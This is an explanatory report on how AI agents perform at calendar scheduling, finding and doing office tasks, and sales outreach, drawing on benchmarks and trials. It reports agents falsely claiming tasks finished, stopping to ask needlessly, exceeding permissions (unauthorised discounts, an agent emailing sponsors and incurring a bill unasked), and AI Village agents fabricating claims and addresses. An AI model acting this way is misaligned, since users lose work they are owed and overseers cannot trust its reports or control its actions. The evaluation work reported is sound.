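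The benchmark has 90 test cases. In half of them, every commitment costs the same to move, and in the other half the costs vary. The researchers ran each case three times with mixed teams, which makes 270 games. Four models played in every game, while Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen 3.6 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro took turns in the fifth seat and played 90 games each. The last three columns below come from the games with varied costs, and lower is better in all three:

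| Model | Meetings placed, equal costs | Meetings placed, varied costs | Excess cost | Information disclosed | Uneven burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 93.3% | 79.3% | 0.53 | 8.56 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 89.6% | 84.4% | 0.38 | 15.27 | 0.96 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.2% | 78.5% | 0.59 | 7.21 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.9% | 81.7% | 0.36 | 8.10 | 0.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.7% | 84.2% | 0.43 | 12.85 | 0.91 |
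| GPT-5.4 Mini | 83.2% | 76.8% | 1.49 | 4.60 | 1.38 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.0% | 77.0% | 0.24 | 3.49 | 0.63 |

The models scheduled only 77% to 93% of their meetings, even though a workable slot always existed. A meeting fails if any of the three agents makes a mistake, so a model's score depends partly on the other two agents, and differences of a few points between models mean little.

Agents can also schedule every meeting and still cause more disruption than necessary. In an analysis of 630 results, each for one model's seat in one scheduling game, the model placed all of its meetings 358 times but caused unnecessary disruption in 26.3% of those cases. The share was 42.1% for GPT-5.4 Mini and 11.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Models that sent more messages per meeting did not reliably end up with less disruptive schedules.

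Zou and colleagues also looked for recurring mistakes in an earlier set of 504 games, in which every agent on a team used the same model. In 74 cases an agent moved an existing meeting without coordinating with the other participants, who in a real office would turn up at the old time. In 37 cases the conversation ended with the agents working from different time slots. Errors could also spread. In one game, a single displaced meeting caused three rounds in a row to fail.

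### What agents give away

An assistant can't arrange a meeting without revealing something about its user's calendar. CalBench measures how much by asking what the other agents have learned. Before any messages, an observer treats each slot as equally likely to be free or busy. If $b_k$ is the probability it assigns to slot $k$ being busy after the conversation, the loss of privacy is

$$\sum_k |b_k - 0.5|$$

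The loss is 0.5 if Tom's agent sends only that he is free at 11:00, and 2 if it sends his availability for all four times in the example.

Language models write in ordinary sentences, so the researchers can't get these probabilities directly from the messages. Instead, after every round, they ask each agent how its beliefs about the others' calendars have changed. They count a complete change of mind as one slot and ignore any change in the wrong direction, then subtract five slots for information that scheduling requires. The scores in the table are probably too low, because a separate model that read the same messages found about 70% more leakage above this allowance.

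An agent that opened the discussion revealed more private information than the others, an average of 4.71 slots' worth compared with 3.78, and did not get a better schedule in return. The first agent to speak usually has to propose times before it knows how much the others will reveal.

Each commitment in CalBench has a private description, which is more sensitive than the time of the commitment and sometimes concerns medical or legal matters. CalBench reports that no agent revealed a description in the main games. In the earlier 504 games, some of which included an agent built to pry, there were 35 such leaks among 36,858 messages. Agents much more often passed on what another agent had told them. A keyword search found 1,757 messages that told a third agent about somebody else's costs or errands. A person who tells one colleague's assistant that Thursday would be difficult may not expect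 the whole group to hear about it.

However, an agent that doesn't say how much a meeting time would inconvenience its user can push the disruption onto someone else. If Priya's agent had rejected 11:00 without adding that she would only have to move an expense report, the others would have taken this as a firm no, and Tom would have lost his client call.

An agent that doesn't mention its costs or constraints can also harm its own user, as when Tom's agent accepted 9:00 without comment. This seems to be what happened with GPT-5.4 Mini. It proposed times about as often as the other models but mentioned its own costs or constraints in only 6.3% of messages, compared with 29.2% for the rest. It also had the most uneven burden of any model and by far the highest excess cost, which counts the disruption to the model's own user.

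Llama 4 Maverick disclosed even less and had both the lowest excess cost and the most even burden, so an agent can protect privacy and still reach a fair result. Which facts an agent reveals seems to matter more than how many. The agent could have said "I could do 9:00, but it would be hard to move what I have then", which would have been enough to make the others consider 11:00 without mentioning the client.

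### Scheduling without a language model

Computer scientists worked on automated meeting scheduling long before language models. CalBench includes several of their protocols, in which programs exchange fixed types of message instead of sentences. In the simplest, IMAP, one participant's program requests a score from each of the other programs for how inconvenient each slot would be, adds up the scores and picks the slot with the lowest total.

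IMAP placed every meeting in all 90 test cases. Its average excess cost was 0.26 with equal costs and 0.32 with varied ones, roughly the same as that of the best language models, which left some meetings unplaced. It achieves these results by disclosing every participant's costs for every slot. It isn't perfect, because it never moves a meeting it has already placed to make room for another.

Protocols that disclose little do much worse. SD-MAP, in which participants only answer yes or no to one slot at a time, placed about 63% of meetings and caused far more disruption. A third protocol, set to maximum privacy, placed fewer than half. The language models placed more meetings than these two protocols but fewer than the open one.

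Agents have little reason to negotiate meeting times within a single company, where the calendar system can already see everyone's availability. Once a language model has worked out from the user's request who needs to attend and for how long, ordinary software can pick the time. Negotiation is more useful when the participants work for different firms, and even then a fixed procedure seems to help. *MASBench* (Chu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five agents with private calendars could find a 20-minute window that suited everyone. When the agents conversed freely, success rates ranged from 1% to 22.5% across four inexpensive models. Rates rose to between 42% and 63.5% when each agent also kept a structured record of the slots already ruled out and the group followed set stages of searching, proposing and voting.

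CalBench assumes that agents tell the truth about their calendars. SocialReasoning-Bench studies a different problem, in which an agent bargains for its own user's preferred time.

### Deciding which meeting gives way

CalBench tells each agent how much every commitment matters, but a real assistant has to work this out from its user's past behavior. *PEARL* (Li, Kim et al., 2026) simulated a year in the calendars of ten invented people, including a chief executive and the head of a research lab. For each person, the agent faced 104 clashes between five events and had to accept one event and decline the rest. It saw the right answer after each decision.

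GPT-5 chose wrongly 35% of the time, compared with 80% for random guessing, so it clearly had some ability to judge which meetings matter. But it barely improved with experience. Its error rate fell by only about 9% in relative terms between the first and last quarters of the year. Giving a smaller model a longer history of past decisions made no consistent difference.

The researchers then trained a model to keep a short written list of the user's priorities and revise it after each clash. Its errors fell by 76% over the year. The invented users had fixed priorities and one right answer for every clash, which must make them easier to learn than real managers. Until an assistant has shown that it learns this way, it is safer to have it suggest which meetings to decline than to let it decline them itself.

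### Time zones, dates and recurring meetings

A model can get a time zone wrong even when the request names it. In an example from *TCP* (2025), a benchmark for planning under time constraints, a colleague's hours were in Central European Time, which is one hour ahead of GMT. The model applied the two-hour summer offset and gave 13:00 GMT as the project's finish time, when the earliest possible time was 14:00. In another case, the model converted Australian time correctly but scheduled work before the project was allowed to start.

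*When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) systematically tests models on awkward time calculations. For example, on the night when clocks go forward, one minute after 1:59 is 3:00, so a meeting can't take place at 2:30. Some places also aren't a whole number of hours from UTC, such as Kathmandu, which is five hours and 45 minutes ahead. On 500 realistically worded questions, GPT-5-nano was right 73.2% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 57.8%, while several small open models scored between 10% and 28%. Some of the errors were only in the format of the answer, and the test left out the strongest models, which would presumably do better.

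Developers can avoid most of this arithmetic by having the agent give the calendar software a local time and a named time zone, so that the software applies the rules. The agent must still pick the right zone and the right day. In one example from *ProEvent* (2026), a benchmark about turning conversations into calendar entries, somebody writes on a Monday about trying a fitness class on Thursday, and a model enters it for Friday. The agent must also tell a plan from an idea. In another example from the benchmark, Chloe is "thinking of scheduling" a book club and asks what everyone thinks, so the agent has to decide whether there is an event yet.

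Agents can make more kinds of mistakes with recurring meetings because calendar software stores both the series and its individual dates. *AuthorityLens* (2026) sets out what an agent must achieve for a task to count as complete. In one task, the agent must cancel one meeting in a series of three and leave the other two, the series itself and its sharing permissions unchanged. For adding a guest to an existing event, the paper requires evidence that the right invitation arrived, and notes that an invitation doesn't mean the guest has accepted.

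These criteria are sensible, but they come without success rates, and the two main benchmarks don't provide any. CalBench has no recurring meetings. EmailBench's event-creation tool has no field for repetition, and its agents had no access to the company directory, where they might have checked which of two Marias the user meant. A firm that wants an agent to manage a weekly team meeting will have to test this itself, preferably on a calendar nobody relies on.

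### Scheduling assistants with real users

Trials of scheduling assistants in daily use are scarce, and the most informative one predates today's language models. *Calendar.help* (Cranshaw, Elwany and colleagues, 2017) describes an assistant called Cal that employees of a large technology company could copy on an email. Cal wrote to the invitees with possible times, sent reminders and booked the meeting. Software ran the process, but people did most of the reading and deciding. When a request didn't fit the standard steps, an expert scheduler took over.

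Between April and August 2016, 178 people made 1,894 requests, and 1,626 of them led to a meeting. That is 86%, although the paper gives 82%. The organisers cancelled the rest, many of which were tests or approaches to job candidates who may not have been interested. Most requests were easy, since 84% were for meetings between two people. Even so, 61% needed the expert at some point, and those took an average of 19.3 minutes of staff time, compared with 2.6 minutes for the others.

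A better model would probably prevent only some of these handovers. Unexpected or multiple replies from an invitee were a factor in 32% of them, and a language model should cope with many of these. The software of the time could extract the intended meeting time from only 39% of a sample of emails, and current models are surely far better at that. But in 27% of the handovers none of the proposed times suited everyone, and in 26% an invitee hadn't answered, which better reading of emails wouldn't fix. Automatic reminders brought in an estimated 15% to 22% more responses, but they also annoyed some people. One job candidate complained that Cal was pushy, and the recruiter had to smooth things over.

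Users' willingness to delegate also depends on who will see the result. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, an open-source agent, for five everyday tasks. The students were content to let it draw up a two-day schedule, which only they would see. They trusted it least to email a professor (3.10 out of 5), and this was also the task where they most wanted it to ask first (4.65 out of 5). Some disliked that the agent had sent the email without showing it to them, even when they rated the result a success. The study was small and didn't include booking a meeting with anyone else. But a meeting invitation is also a message to other people, so users may well want to see it before it goes out.

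## Can agents find and finish work without being asked?

In the tests described so far, somebody gave the agent its task, but an always-on assistant has to find its own tasks. It regularly reads its user's mail, chats, calendar and files, works out what the user owes other people, and does it. In a simulated office, the best agents find nearly all the requests waiting for their user. Some of them also find old requests that somebody has already dealt with, and all of them do a good part of the work wrong.

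Several companies launched assistants of this kind in 2026. Microsoft (2026) announced Scout in June and describes such agents as having their own identity and acting without needing a prompt each time. Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots followed in September, and Anthropic released a preview of Claude Duet in October. According to *Anthropic joins Meta and OpenAI’s personal AI assistant race with Duet* (Shao, 2026), Duet checks the user's accounts every few hours for things like unpaid invoices, drafts reminders, and messages the user when it has finished or needs a decision. Meta says that more than 10 million people set up Muse in about its first six weeks, and that about a quarter of them use it on any given day.

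### A simulated company with 120 open tasks

The most detailed evidence comes from AutoBuddy-Bench, which Microsoft researchers published in November 2026. *AutoBuddy* (Chen, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues, 2026) simulates six months at a company and takes 94 snapshots, each showing one employee's mail, chats, calendar, files and business records on one day. The snapshots contain 120 tasks that the employees still have to do, mixed in with answered requests, colleagues' work and background material. In 49 of these, the agent has to change records in business software, for example by closing support tickets or sending invoices. Another 54 involve writing or updating a document, and the rest are headcount reports and decisions about machine-learning experiments.

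The agent works in three stages. It first reads enough to learn who its user is and which projects they work on. Then it searches the workspace and lists open tasks, each with its evidence and a short brief. It has read-only access during these two stages. Finally, a fresh session with permission to make changes works on each task. The session starts from the brief but can go back to the original messages. The researchers ran this agent with 17 models, three times each.

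### Separate scores for finding and doing

Two numbers describe how well an agent finds work. Recall is the share of the 120 real tasks that appear on its list. Precision falls when the list also contains false alarms:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{real tasks listed}}{\text{real tasks listed} + \text{false alarms}}$$

A listed item counts as a real task if it cites the message that contains the request. Listing an answered request as already done is not an error.

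Software grades execution by checking what changed in the workspace, as in τ-bench. A business-software task passes only if every record ends in the right state, no unrelated record has changed and the requester has received an email about it. Document tasks can earn partial credit, with half of the credit for content. The end-to-end score averages these results over all tasks, counting tasks the agent never found as zero, so it is roughly recall multiplied by the execution score. For Claude Opus 5.5, that is 0.947 × 0.739, or about 0.70.

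| Rank | Model | Precision | Recall | Execution | End to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.905 | 0.947 | 0.739 | 0.698 |
| 2 | Claude Opus 5 | 0.691 | 0.975 | 0.698 | 0.680 |
| 3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.947 | 0.970 | 0.676 | 0.654 |
| 4 | Grok 4.7 | 0.605 | 0.941 | 0.676 | 0.635 |
| 7 | GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.904 | 0.989 | 0.548 | 0.541 |
| 14 | GPT-6 Luna | 0.895 | 0.828 | 0.392 | 0.325 |
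| 17 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.321 | 0.503 | 0.471 | 0.234 |

The weakest models fail mostly at finding tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 fails to find about 60 of the 120 tasks in each run. The top five models miss between three and nine, and lose credit mostly on tasks they find but don't complete correctly. Business software tasks make up about 40% of the total but account for 48% to 56% of the credit these models lose.

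Recall may be lower in a real office, because every request in the benchmark states what the right outcome depends on, and the agent searches only the period in which that day's tasks arose. But Chen and colleagues didn't test Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or any Google model, so the best current agents may do better than those in the table.

### Finished work and other people's work

The agents raised 1,663 false alarms over 51 runs. In 60% of them, the agent reopened a request that somebody had answered on an earlier day. In 28% it took on a request addressed to a colleague, and in the remaining 13% or so it made a task out of background material. The agents very rarely invented evidence, since 99.6% of the records they cited exist. They misjudged whether real messages left anything for their user to do.

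Models differ widely in how often they reopen finished items and take on colleagues' requests. Grok 4.7 reopened 68 finished items per run, while GPT-5.6 Sol reopened fewer than five. Claude Haiku 4.5 took on 71 colleagues' requests per run, and even Claude Opus 5, which ranked second overall, took on 17.

False alarms don't lower the end-to-end score, because the researchers let the agents carry out only items that matched a real task. In a live account, Grok 4.7 might have sent a client the same document twice, or reread the thread and noticed that the matter was closed. We can't tell from the benchmark how often each would happen. For an assistant that acts without supervision, I would therefore give precision much more weight than the ranking does. GPT-5.6 Sol trails Claude Opus 5 by 0.026 in the overall score, but it raised about seven false alarms per run, compared with 53 for Claude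 Opus 5, and that difference probably matters more.

### What happened to the tasks they found

Across all 17 models, the agents carried out 4,943 tasks that they had correctly identified:

| Outcome | Share |
|---|---|
| Full credit | 49.8% |
| Stopped to ask, or reported a block | 17.9% |
| Right target, but wrong or incomplete content | 15.0% |
| Wrong record, audience or channel | 10.2% |
| Reported the work done without making a change that could count | 5.3% |
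| Misjudged whether the question had an answer, or used the wrong format | 1.9% |

Some of these failures would hardly matter to a user. In one task, a colleague asked in a chat which jobs in an experiment had failed and why, and added that she still hadn't received anything by email. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both found the two failed jobs and the reasons. Claude Opus 5.5 emailed her the reasons and passed, while GPT-5.6 Sol answered in the chat and scored zero. It had left out "by email" when it wrote its brief. A similar omission could be serious if the missing words were "but don't tell the client yet".

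Other errors of this type would matter in any office. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 once shared a document with a colleague instead of the three people outside the company who should have received it, and they would have kept waiting.

The measured false completion rate of 5.3% covers only agents that claimed success and had changed nothing relevant. An agent that updates the wrong record and reports the job as done has also misled its user, but the table counts that as a wrong target. If every agent in the last four rows reported success, the rate would be about 32%. The true rate is between 5.3% and 32%, and a higher figure would fit better with Zapier's analysis of older models, in which false completions made up most failures.

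Even the narrow rate reaches 27.5% for GPT-5.4 mini. In one attempt, a colleague wanted an update on a project review added to a particular notes document. The agent found an old thread where its user had written that the review had already gone out. It took this as proof that the task was complete, changed nothing and reported it as done.

### Is stopping to ask a failure?

GPT-6.1 Sol has the highest recall of any model, 98.9%, and misses only one or two tasks per run. But it ranks seventh because it stops to ask, or reports that it is blocked, in 41.0% of the tasks it takes up. The figure is 55.1% for GPT-6 Luna, but 11.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.3% for Claude Opus 5.5.

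When GPT-6.1 Sol does go ahead, it seems to do about as well as the leader. If each stopped task earned 0.2, which is what it got in one documented case, its average on the others would be

$$\frac{0.548 - 0.41 \times 0.2}{1 - 0.41} \approx 0.79$$

The same calculation gives 0.78 for Claude Opus 5.5. The comparison is rough because nobody has published the average credit for stopped tasks, and GPT-6.1 Sol may be stopping on the harder ones.

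The test penalises agents unusually heavily for asking questions. The agent has permission for every change in advance, gets one session per task, and has nobody to answer its questions. Asking one therefore ends the task, whereas in an office it would usually only delay it.

Some of the questions agents asked were unnecessary. On three tasks that involved summarising a risk ledger, GPT-6.1 Sol asked for more material in every run, although the material available was enough for Claude Opus 5.5 to get full marks on all nine of its attempts.

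I find another case much easier to defend. One person sent an employee two requests about unsent invoices on the same day. The first, by email, was to send all those with a balance of 1,500 or more, whatever their due date. The other, by chat, was to send those that were past due and had any positive balance. GPT-6 Luna treated the two messages as one task with conflicting rules, asked which rule applied, and sent nothing. It scored zero on both because the benchmark treats them as separate tasks.

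A careful assistant might have wondered whether the second message corrected the first. If it did, sending a large invoice that wasn't yet due would have been a mistake that couldn't be undone. But while it waited, the agent could have sent the invoices that met both rules, since those had to go out on either reading. Stops like this account for 28.9% of the benchmark's outcomes in business software, and Chen and colleagues trace them to pairs of same-day requests about one account.

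The true rate of needless questions is unknown, but it is at most 17.9%. The scoring also does little to separate an honest question from a false claim, though a user would much prefer the question. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.2 when it asked for more material, while GPT-5.4 mini scored 0.27 when it falsely claimed to have finished, because it had looked at some of the right evidence.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that gives credit for stopping, suggests that most models stop too rarely. It contains 263 pairs of tasks. In one version of each pair the agent should go ahead, and in the other it should refuse or ask because of a small change, such as a missing detail or a contradiction. On average, 17 models handled 80.6% of the first kind correctly but only 59.1% of the second. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs. The models were no more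 careful when a task involved changing records than when it only called for a report. In one case, seven of them cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other.

Liu and colleagues didn't test the GPT-6 models, so it isn't clear whether those models stop in the right places or just stop more often. A firm could find out by giving the agent a mix of clear and contradictory requests and counting how many questions it asks about each kind.

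### Needs that nobody has stated

Every task in AutoBuddy-Bench begins with a message containing a request. Spotting a problem that nobody has raised is harder, and fewer tests cover it than their titles suggest. For instance, *UniClawBench* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for "proactive agents", but each of its tasks comes with a user's instruction.

An earlier benchmark, PROBE, does test this. In *Beyond Reactivity*, Pasternak, Rajagopal and colleagues (2025) gave models about 80 invented workplace documents at a time, with a problem such as a missed deadline hidden in a few of them. The model had to identify the problem and choose the one action, out of about 25, that would fix it. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, at 40%. Those models are old now, and the task is not easy for people either. Three human annotators averaged 67% on choosing the action, even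 with the irrelevant documents removed and the others summarised.

Another approach is for the agent to propose a task and wait for the user's answer. *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (Nathani, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with PARE, a benchmark in which the agent watches a simulated user's phone and suggests tasks, which the user accepts or rejects. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 78.2% of its proposals accepted and achieved the user's goal in 42.0% of runs. It achieved the goal in all four runs for only 18.2% of the 143 scenarios, so even an agent with good suggestions may not make them, or carry them out, reliably. Timing was part of the difficulty, as in about 18% of cases the simulated user put the proposal aside to look around first, for example to read an email that the agent had already read in full.

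People who judge unprompted help object most often to too much of it. In *HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 20 annotators assessed 8,000 responses from ten models, which could do nothing, give a reminder, prepare something or act. The annotators rejected 3,575 responses, and 61.2% of those came too early or went too far. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest acceptance rate, 72.9%, and took no action in 30% of its responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro took no action in only 4% and had an acceptance rate of 55.8%. The scenarios are invented and include many moments when the right response is to wait, so the figures don't show how often an assistant should stay quiet in practice. Waiting can count as a success in *HALO*, but not in the end-to-end score of AutoBuddy-Bench.

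An agent can also have permission to act but exceed its limits. In one scenario that Pei and colleagues describe, a stored note allowed the assistant to send a family message containing only the words "kitchen sneakers". Qwen 3.8 27B sent exactly that, and the annotator accepted it. Claude Opus 5.5 had read the same note but added a name, a place and a request for Saturday morning.

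## Can agents do sales outreach and keep customer records?

Agents seem able to hold a sales conversation in text chat about as well as ordinary sales staff, and recent models get most simple changes to customer records right. There is very little independent evidence that they can win business by writing to strangers. Most published figures on this come from firms that sell AI outreach or marketing services, and usually measure replies rather than sales.

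### The steps of outreach

Outreach is a chain of small jobs, and some have much better evidence than others:

| Step | What the agent has to get right | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Find prospects | Real people with working addresses | Anecdotes |
| Research them | True and relevant facts | Anecdotes |
| Write | A message worth answering | A randomised trial of ordinary work email |
| Send | Reaching the inbox | A marketing agency's figures |
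| Follow up | Persistence without pestering | Almost none for AI outreach |
| Answer replies | Accuracy, and no unauthorised promises | Randomised trials in text chat |
| Book a meeting | The right people and time | Scheduling benchmarks, and a trial of AI help for human sellers |
| Log the result | The right change to the right record | Several benchmarks |

The number of sales from an email campaign depends on three rates as well as on the number of emails:

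$$\text{sales} = \text{emails} \times \frac{\text{replies}}{\text{emails}} \times \frac{\text{meetings}}{\text{replies}} \times \frac{\text{sales}}{\text{meetings}}$$

Vendors mostly advertise reply rates, but a campaign can double its reply rate without increasing sales if the extra replies come from people who want the emails to stop.

### Cold email

The largest comparison of AI and human cold email comes from Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency. It compared 50,000 emails written by AI with 50,000 written by people, matched on the type of recipient, the age of the sender's domain and a few other factors. The AI emails got replies 4.1% of the time and the human ones 5.2%. The gap has narrowed since 2024, when the AI reply rate was 2.8%, and AI did better than people in emails to software companies. But 8% of the AI emails were flagged as spam, compared with 3% of the human ones.

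The emails were not assigned at random. Something Inc. notes that the agency combined data from several sending platforms, so firms that use AI may also differ in what they sell or how many emails they send. Both groups had a 6% bounce rate, which suggests that their address lists were about equally accurate. The replies also include refusals.

A vendor's claim can fall apart with one division. TechIntelPro's *AI-Personalized Cold Emails Achieve 3.2% Reply Rate, 2-3x Industry Average* (2026) carries a press release from LeadHaste, an outreach company, which puts the usual rate of positive replies at 1% to 1.5%. The method note in LeadHaste's *B2B Cold Email Reply Rates Jump 2-3x When AI Personalization Replaces Templates* defines the rate as positive replies divided by delivered emails. It gives more than 18,000 of the first and more than 10 million of the second:

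$$\frac{18{,}000}{10{,}000{,}000} = 0.18\%$$

The 3.2% rate may describe only some of the campaigns. Across all of them, LeadHaste's own numbers imply a rate far below the average it says it beats.

The best randomised evidence on AI-written email comes from ordinary work email rather than sales. In *Playful AI in Professional Email* (Ben-Zion and Lazebnik, 2026), 121 employees at six companies sent their normal work email under three conditions: unaided, rewritten by GPT-5 in a playful tone, and rewritten by GPT-5 in a professional tone. Across 16,880 emails, neither kind of rewriting directly changed how often people opened the emails, how often they replied or how fast. Emails with a more positive tone did get more replies, but employees may write more warmly to people who tend to answer. Many recipients presumably knew the sender, so the result may not carry over to strangers. Still,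 it is a reason to doubt that better wording alone will do much to increase sales.

More relevant trials are under way or planned. Utrecht University's *Welcome to our study on Generative AI effectiveness in email* describes a test of AI-personalised email with the consulting firm KPMG. *AI Tool Use, Take-Up, and Learning*, a registered randomised trial at a large technology company, measures how many deals sales staff win when they have AI tools.

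One field experiment has measured AI's effect on meetings and sales, but people did the selling. Stockholm School of Economics' *AI that fits your personality boosts sales meetings by 40 percent* describes a trial at a large pharmaceutical company. Salespeople whose AI tool was adapted to their way of working booked 40% more meetings and sold 16% more than a control group. Those with the tool's standard version booked 20% fewer meetings and sold 20% less.

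In the first group, meetings rose by 40% but sales rose by only 16%, so sales per meeting fell by about 17%. The extra meetings were probably with less interested customers. A firm that counted only meetings would have thought the tool more than twice as valuable as it was.

### Selling by chat

Chat on a shop's website is easier than outreach because the customer has already arrived. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) reports several randomised experiments that a large online retail platform ran on its own customers. In one, according to Tannenbaum's *Selling in the Wild* (2026), a chatbot that answered questions before a purchase raised sales by 16.3% compared with offering no such service. Return rates and customer ratings did not get worse. The 2025 paper describes its estimates as short-run effects.

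Tannenbaum's own trial is much larger, but he founded and runs the company whose agent it tests. The agent, Javo, is an open-weight model trained on 4.6 million commercial conversations. From May to September 2026, software randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors on 100 websites to Javo, to an agent that used GPT-5.2, to no agent or, on 20 of the sites, to the site's chat staff.

| Comparison | Outcome | Difference with Javo | 95% interval |
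|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | Revenue per visitor | +10.0% | +5.1% to +14.9% |
| GPT-5.2 agent | Purchases, bookings or leads among people who chatted | +21.6% | +16.9% to +26.3% |
| GPT-5.2 agent | Revenue per visitor | +16.9% | +11.2% to +22.6% |
| Human staff | Purchases, bookings or leads among people who chatted | +0.5% | −5.0% to +6.0% |

A conversation cost $0.06 with Javo and $3.40 with a person. If the results hold, a company could use Javo instead of people for much of its sales chat and lose few sales.

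Some of the numbers are hard to reconcile, however. If Javo earned 10.0% more than no agent and 16.9% more than the GPT-5.2 agent, the GPT-5.2 agent must have earned less than no agent at all:

$$\frac{1.100}{1.169} \approx 0.94$$

A 6% loss from adding a chatbot would be an important finding, but the paper doesn't discuss it. The intervals are wide enough that the true loss could be zero.

The 16.9% difference is also surprisingly large, since Tannenbaum had expected 1% to 4%. Only about 8% of visitors opened the chat, and the rest saw the same site whichever agent they had been assigned, so the whole difference must come from that 8%. They bought 21.6% more often. Unless they also placed larger orders, they would have to bring in almost four-fifths of all revenue to produce a 16.9% difference.

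The paper also gives the permitted shortfall against human staff as 10% in one place and 7% in another, though Javo's result meets both. The revenue figures are meant to subtract refunds up to 30 October, but the paper came out before that date. Tannenbaum acknowledges that nobody registered the study in advance or reviewed its statistics independently. Until someone outside the company reviews them, the results are strong enough to justify a firm running its own trial but not to predict what it would earn.

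Independent researchers have found an even larger advantage for AI in a task close to selling. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm ask people in text chats to donate real money to Save the Children. The AI was more than three times as effective as the canvassers.

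The advantage may depend on writing quickly and at length. In a related experiment on political opinions, elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than coached debaters. A voice agent can't talk much faster than a person, so it may lose most of this advantage on the phone. The participants had also agreed to take part in a study, whereas most people who get a cold email never start a conversation.

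### Selling by phone

The best-known experiment with sales calls, which Luo and colleagues reported in 2019, predates today's language models. Chatbots or human workers called customers about renewing a loan. According to Tannenbaum's summary, the chatbots sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones when customers didn't know they were talking to a machine. When the chatbot said at the start that it was a machine, purchases fell by more than 79.7%.

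People may be more used to talking to AI now. Javo introduced itself as an AI and still matched human staff in Tannenbaum's trial, but the customers had chosen to open the chat. No comparable recent trial shows how people react when an AI calls them unexpectedly.

Newer voice agents seem weakest at the hardest part of a sales call, handling objections and closing the sale. In *Cloning a Conversational Voice AI Agent from Call Recording Datasets for Telesales* (2025), seven experienced evaluators scored recorded calls without knowing whether the seller was a person or an AI. They rated the AI lower than people on those skills, but about as highly for its introduction and product description. A revised version made up much of the difference. However, these ratings are opinions of recordings, and a highly rated call may not lead to a sale.

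AI may be more immediately useful for deciding when a human caller should give up. *Learning When to Quit in Sales Conversations* (2025) describes a model that reads the transcript during a call and advises the salesperson to continue or stop. Applied to real sales conversations, it cut the time spent on failed calls by 54% while keeping nearly all the sales. On a campaign outside its training data, the expected gain in sales was 16%, because callers could spend the saved time calling other people. The paper leaves a field experiment with live salespeople to future work.

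### What goes wrong when agents write to strangers

An agent that sends emails in bulk can repeat the same error in every one. The clearest example comes from AI Village, a public project in which several agents pursue open-ended goals with their own computers and internet access. In 2025, four Claude models in the project tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists over two weeks. Tekofsky reports in *What Do We Tell the Humans?* that most of the emails contained errors or fabrications. The agents had also made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone.

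One group of emails promoted a tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits. Only one charity, Heifer International, replied, and it declined. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool. Within a few dozen emails, the agents were telling other charities that Heifer was deploying the tool around the world. Claude Opus 4.1 made this claim even though the rejection was in its own notes.

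These models are old, and Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven truthful emails in the same project. But errors could spread the same way in any agent that uses its earlier messages as source material. A firm can reduce the risk by giving the agent a fixed list of approved claims about the product and requiring a source link for every fact about a prospect. Checking a link takes seconds and can catch a false statement before the email is sent, such as "I loved your talk in Berlin" to someone who has never been there.

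Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 also wrote to Heifer separately, and two employees had to reply. Duplicate contact is likely whenever several agents, or an agent and a salesperson, work from separate lists. Software can prevent most of it by checking one shared record for the person and the company before sending any email.

Agents may also make unauthorised offers, which a firm may have to honour. In Tannenbaum's trial, both AI agents had instructions not to invent discounts, and a filter compared their prices and offers with the shop's data. Auditors still found three unauthorised offers by the GPT-5.2 agent, and none by Javo. An agent also had to be paused on two sites after an alarm for unauthorised discounts.

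Training a model to respect such limits seems to reduce sales only slightly. On a test with simulated customers, Javo scored 7.01 out of 10, and a version without the examples of permitted and forbidden behaviour scored 7.13. On τ-bench's retail tasks, which require following a shop's policy, Javo completed 73% and the version without those examples completed 58%.

An agent with more freedom can commit its user to much more than a discount. The Guardian reported on an agent called Gaskell that was organising an event in Manchester. It emailed about two dozen potential sponsors, including the intelligence agency GCHQ, without the reporter's knowledge. After the reporter suggested catering, it negotiated with a local firm and ran up a bill of £1,426.20. Gaskell had no credit card, so the people working with it could stop the order.

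Even an accurate, well-meant email can annoy people. AI Village emailed the programmer Rob Pike to thank him for his work, and Willison describes Pike's reaction as rage. The project has since told its agents not to send unsolicited email.

An agent can write another thousand emails at almost no cost, so a firm may try to make up for a low reply rate by sending more. Mail providers judge senders partly by the share of recipients who report their messages as spam, and Google tells bulk senders to keep that share below 0.3%. If a firm exceeds that threshold, its invoices and replies to existing customers may also go to spam. Sending limits therefore belong in the mail software, where the agent can't change them.

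More capable models don't necessarily attract more interest either. Tekofsky (2026) reports in *More capable AI, less money raised* that AI Village agents raised about $2,000 for charity in 2025 but only $510 in 2026. The later agents did more impressive work, including several websites and a promotional video, but they aimed most of their promotion at other AIs. The comparison is imperfect because human viewers were the main donors in 2025, and fewer of them followed the project in 2026.

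### Rules on commercial email and automated calls

In the United States, the CAN-SPAM Act lets a company email people who haven't agreed to hear from it, including at work. The email must have an honest sender name and subject line, make clear that it is an advertisement, and give a postal address and a way to opt out. If someone opts out, the company must stop emailing them within ten business days. The company still has these duties if it uses an agent or an outside agency.

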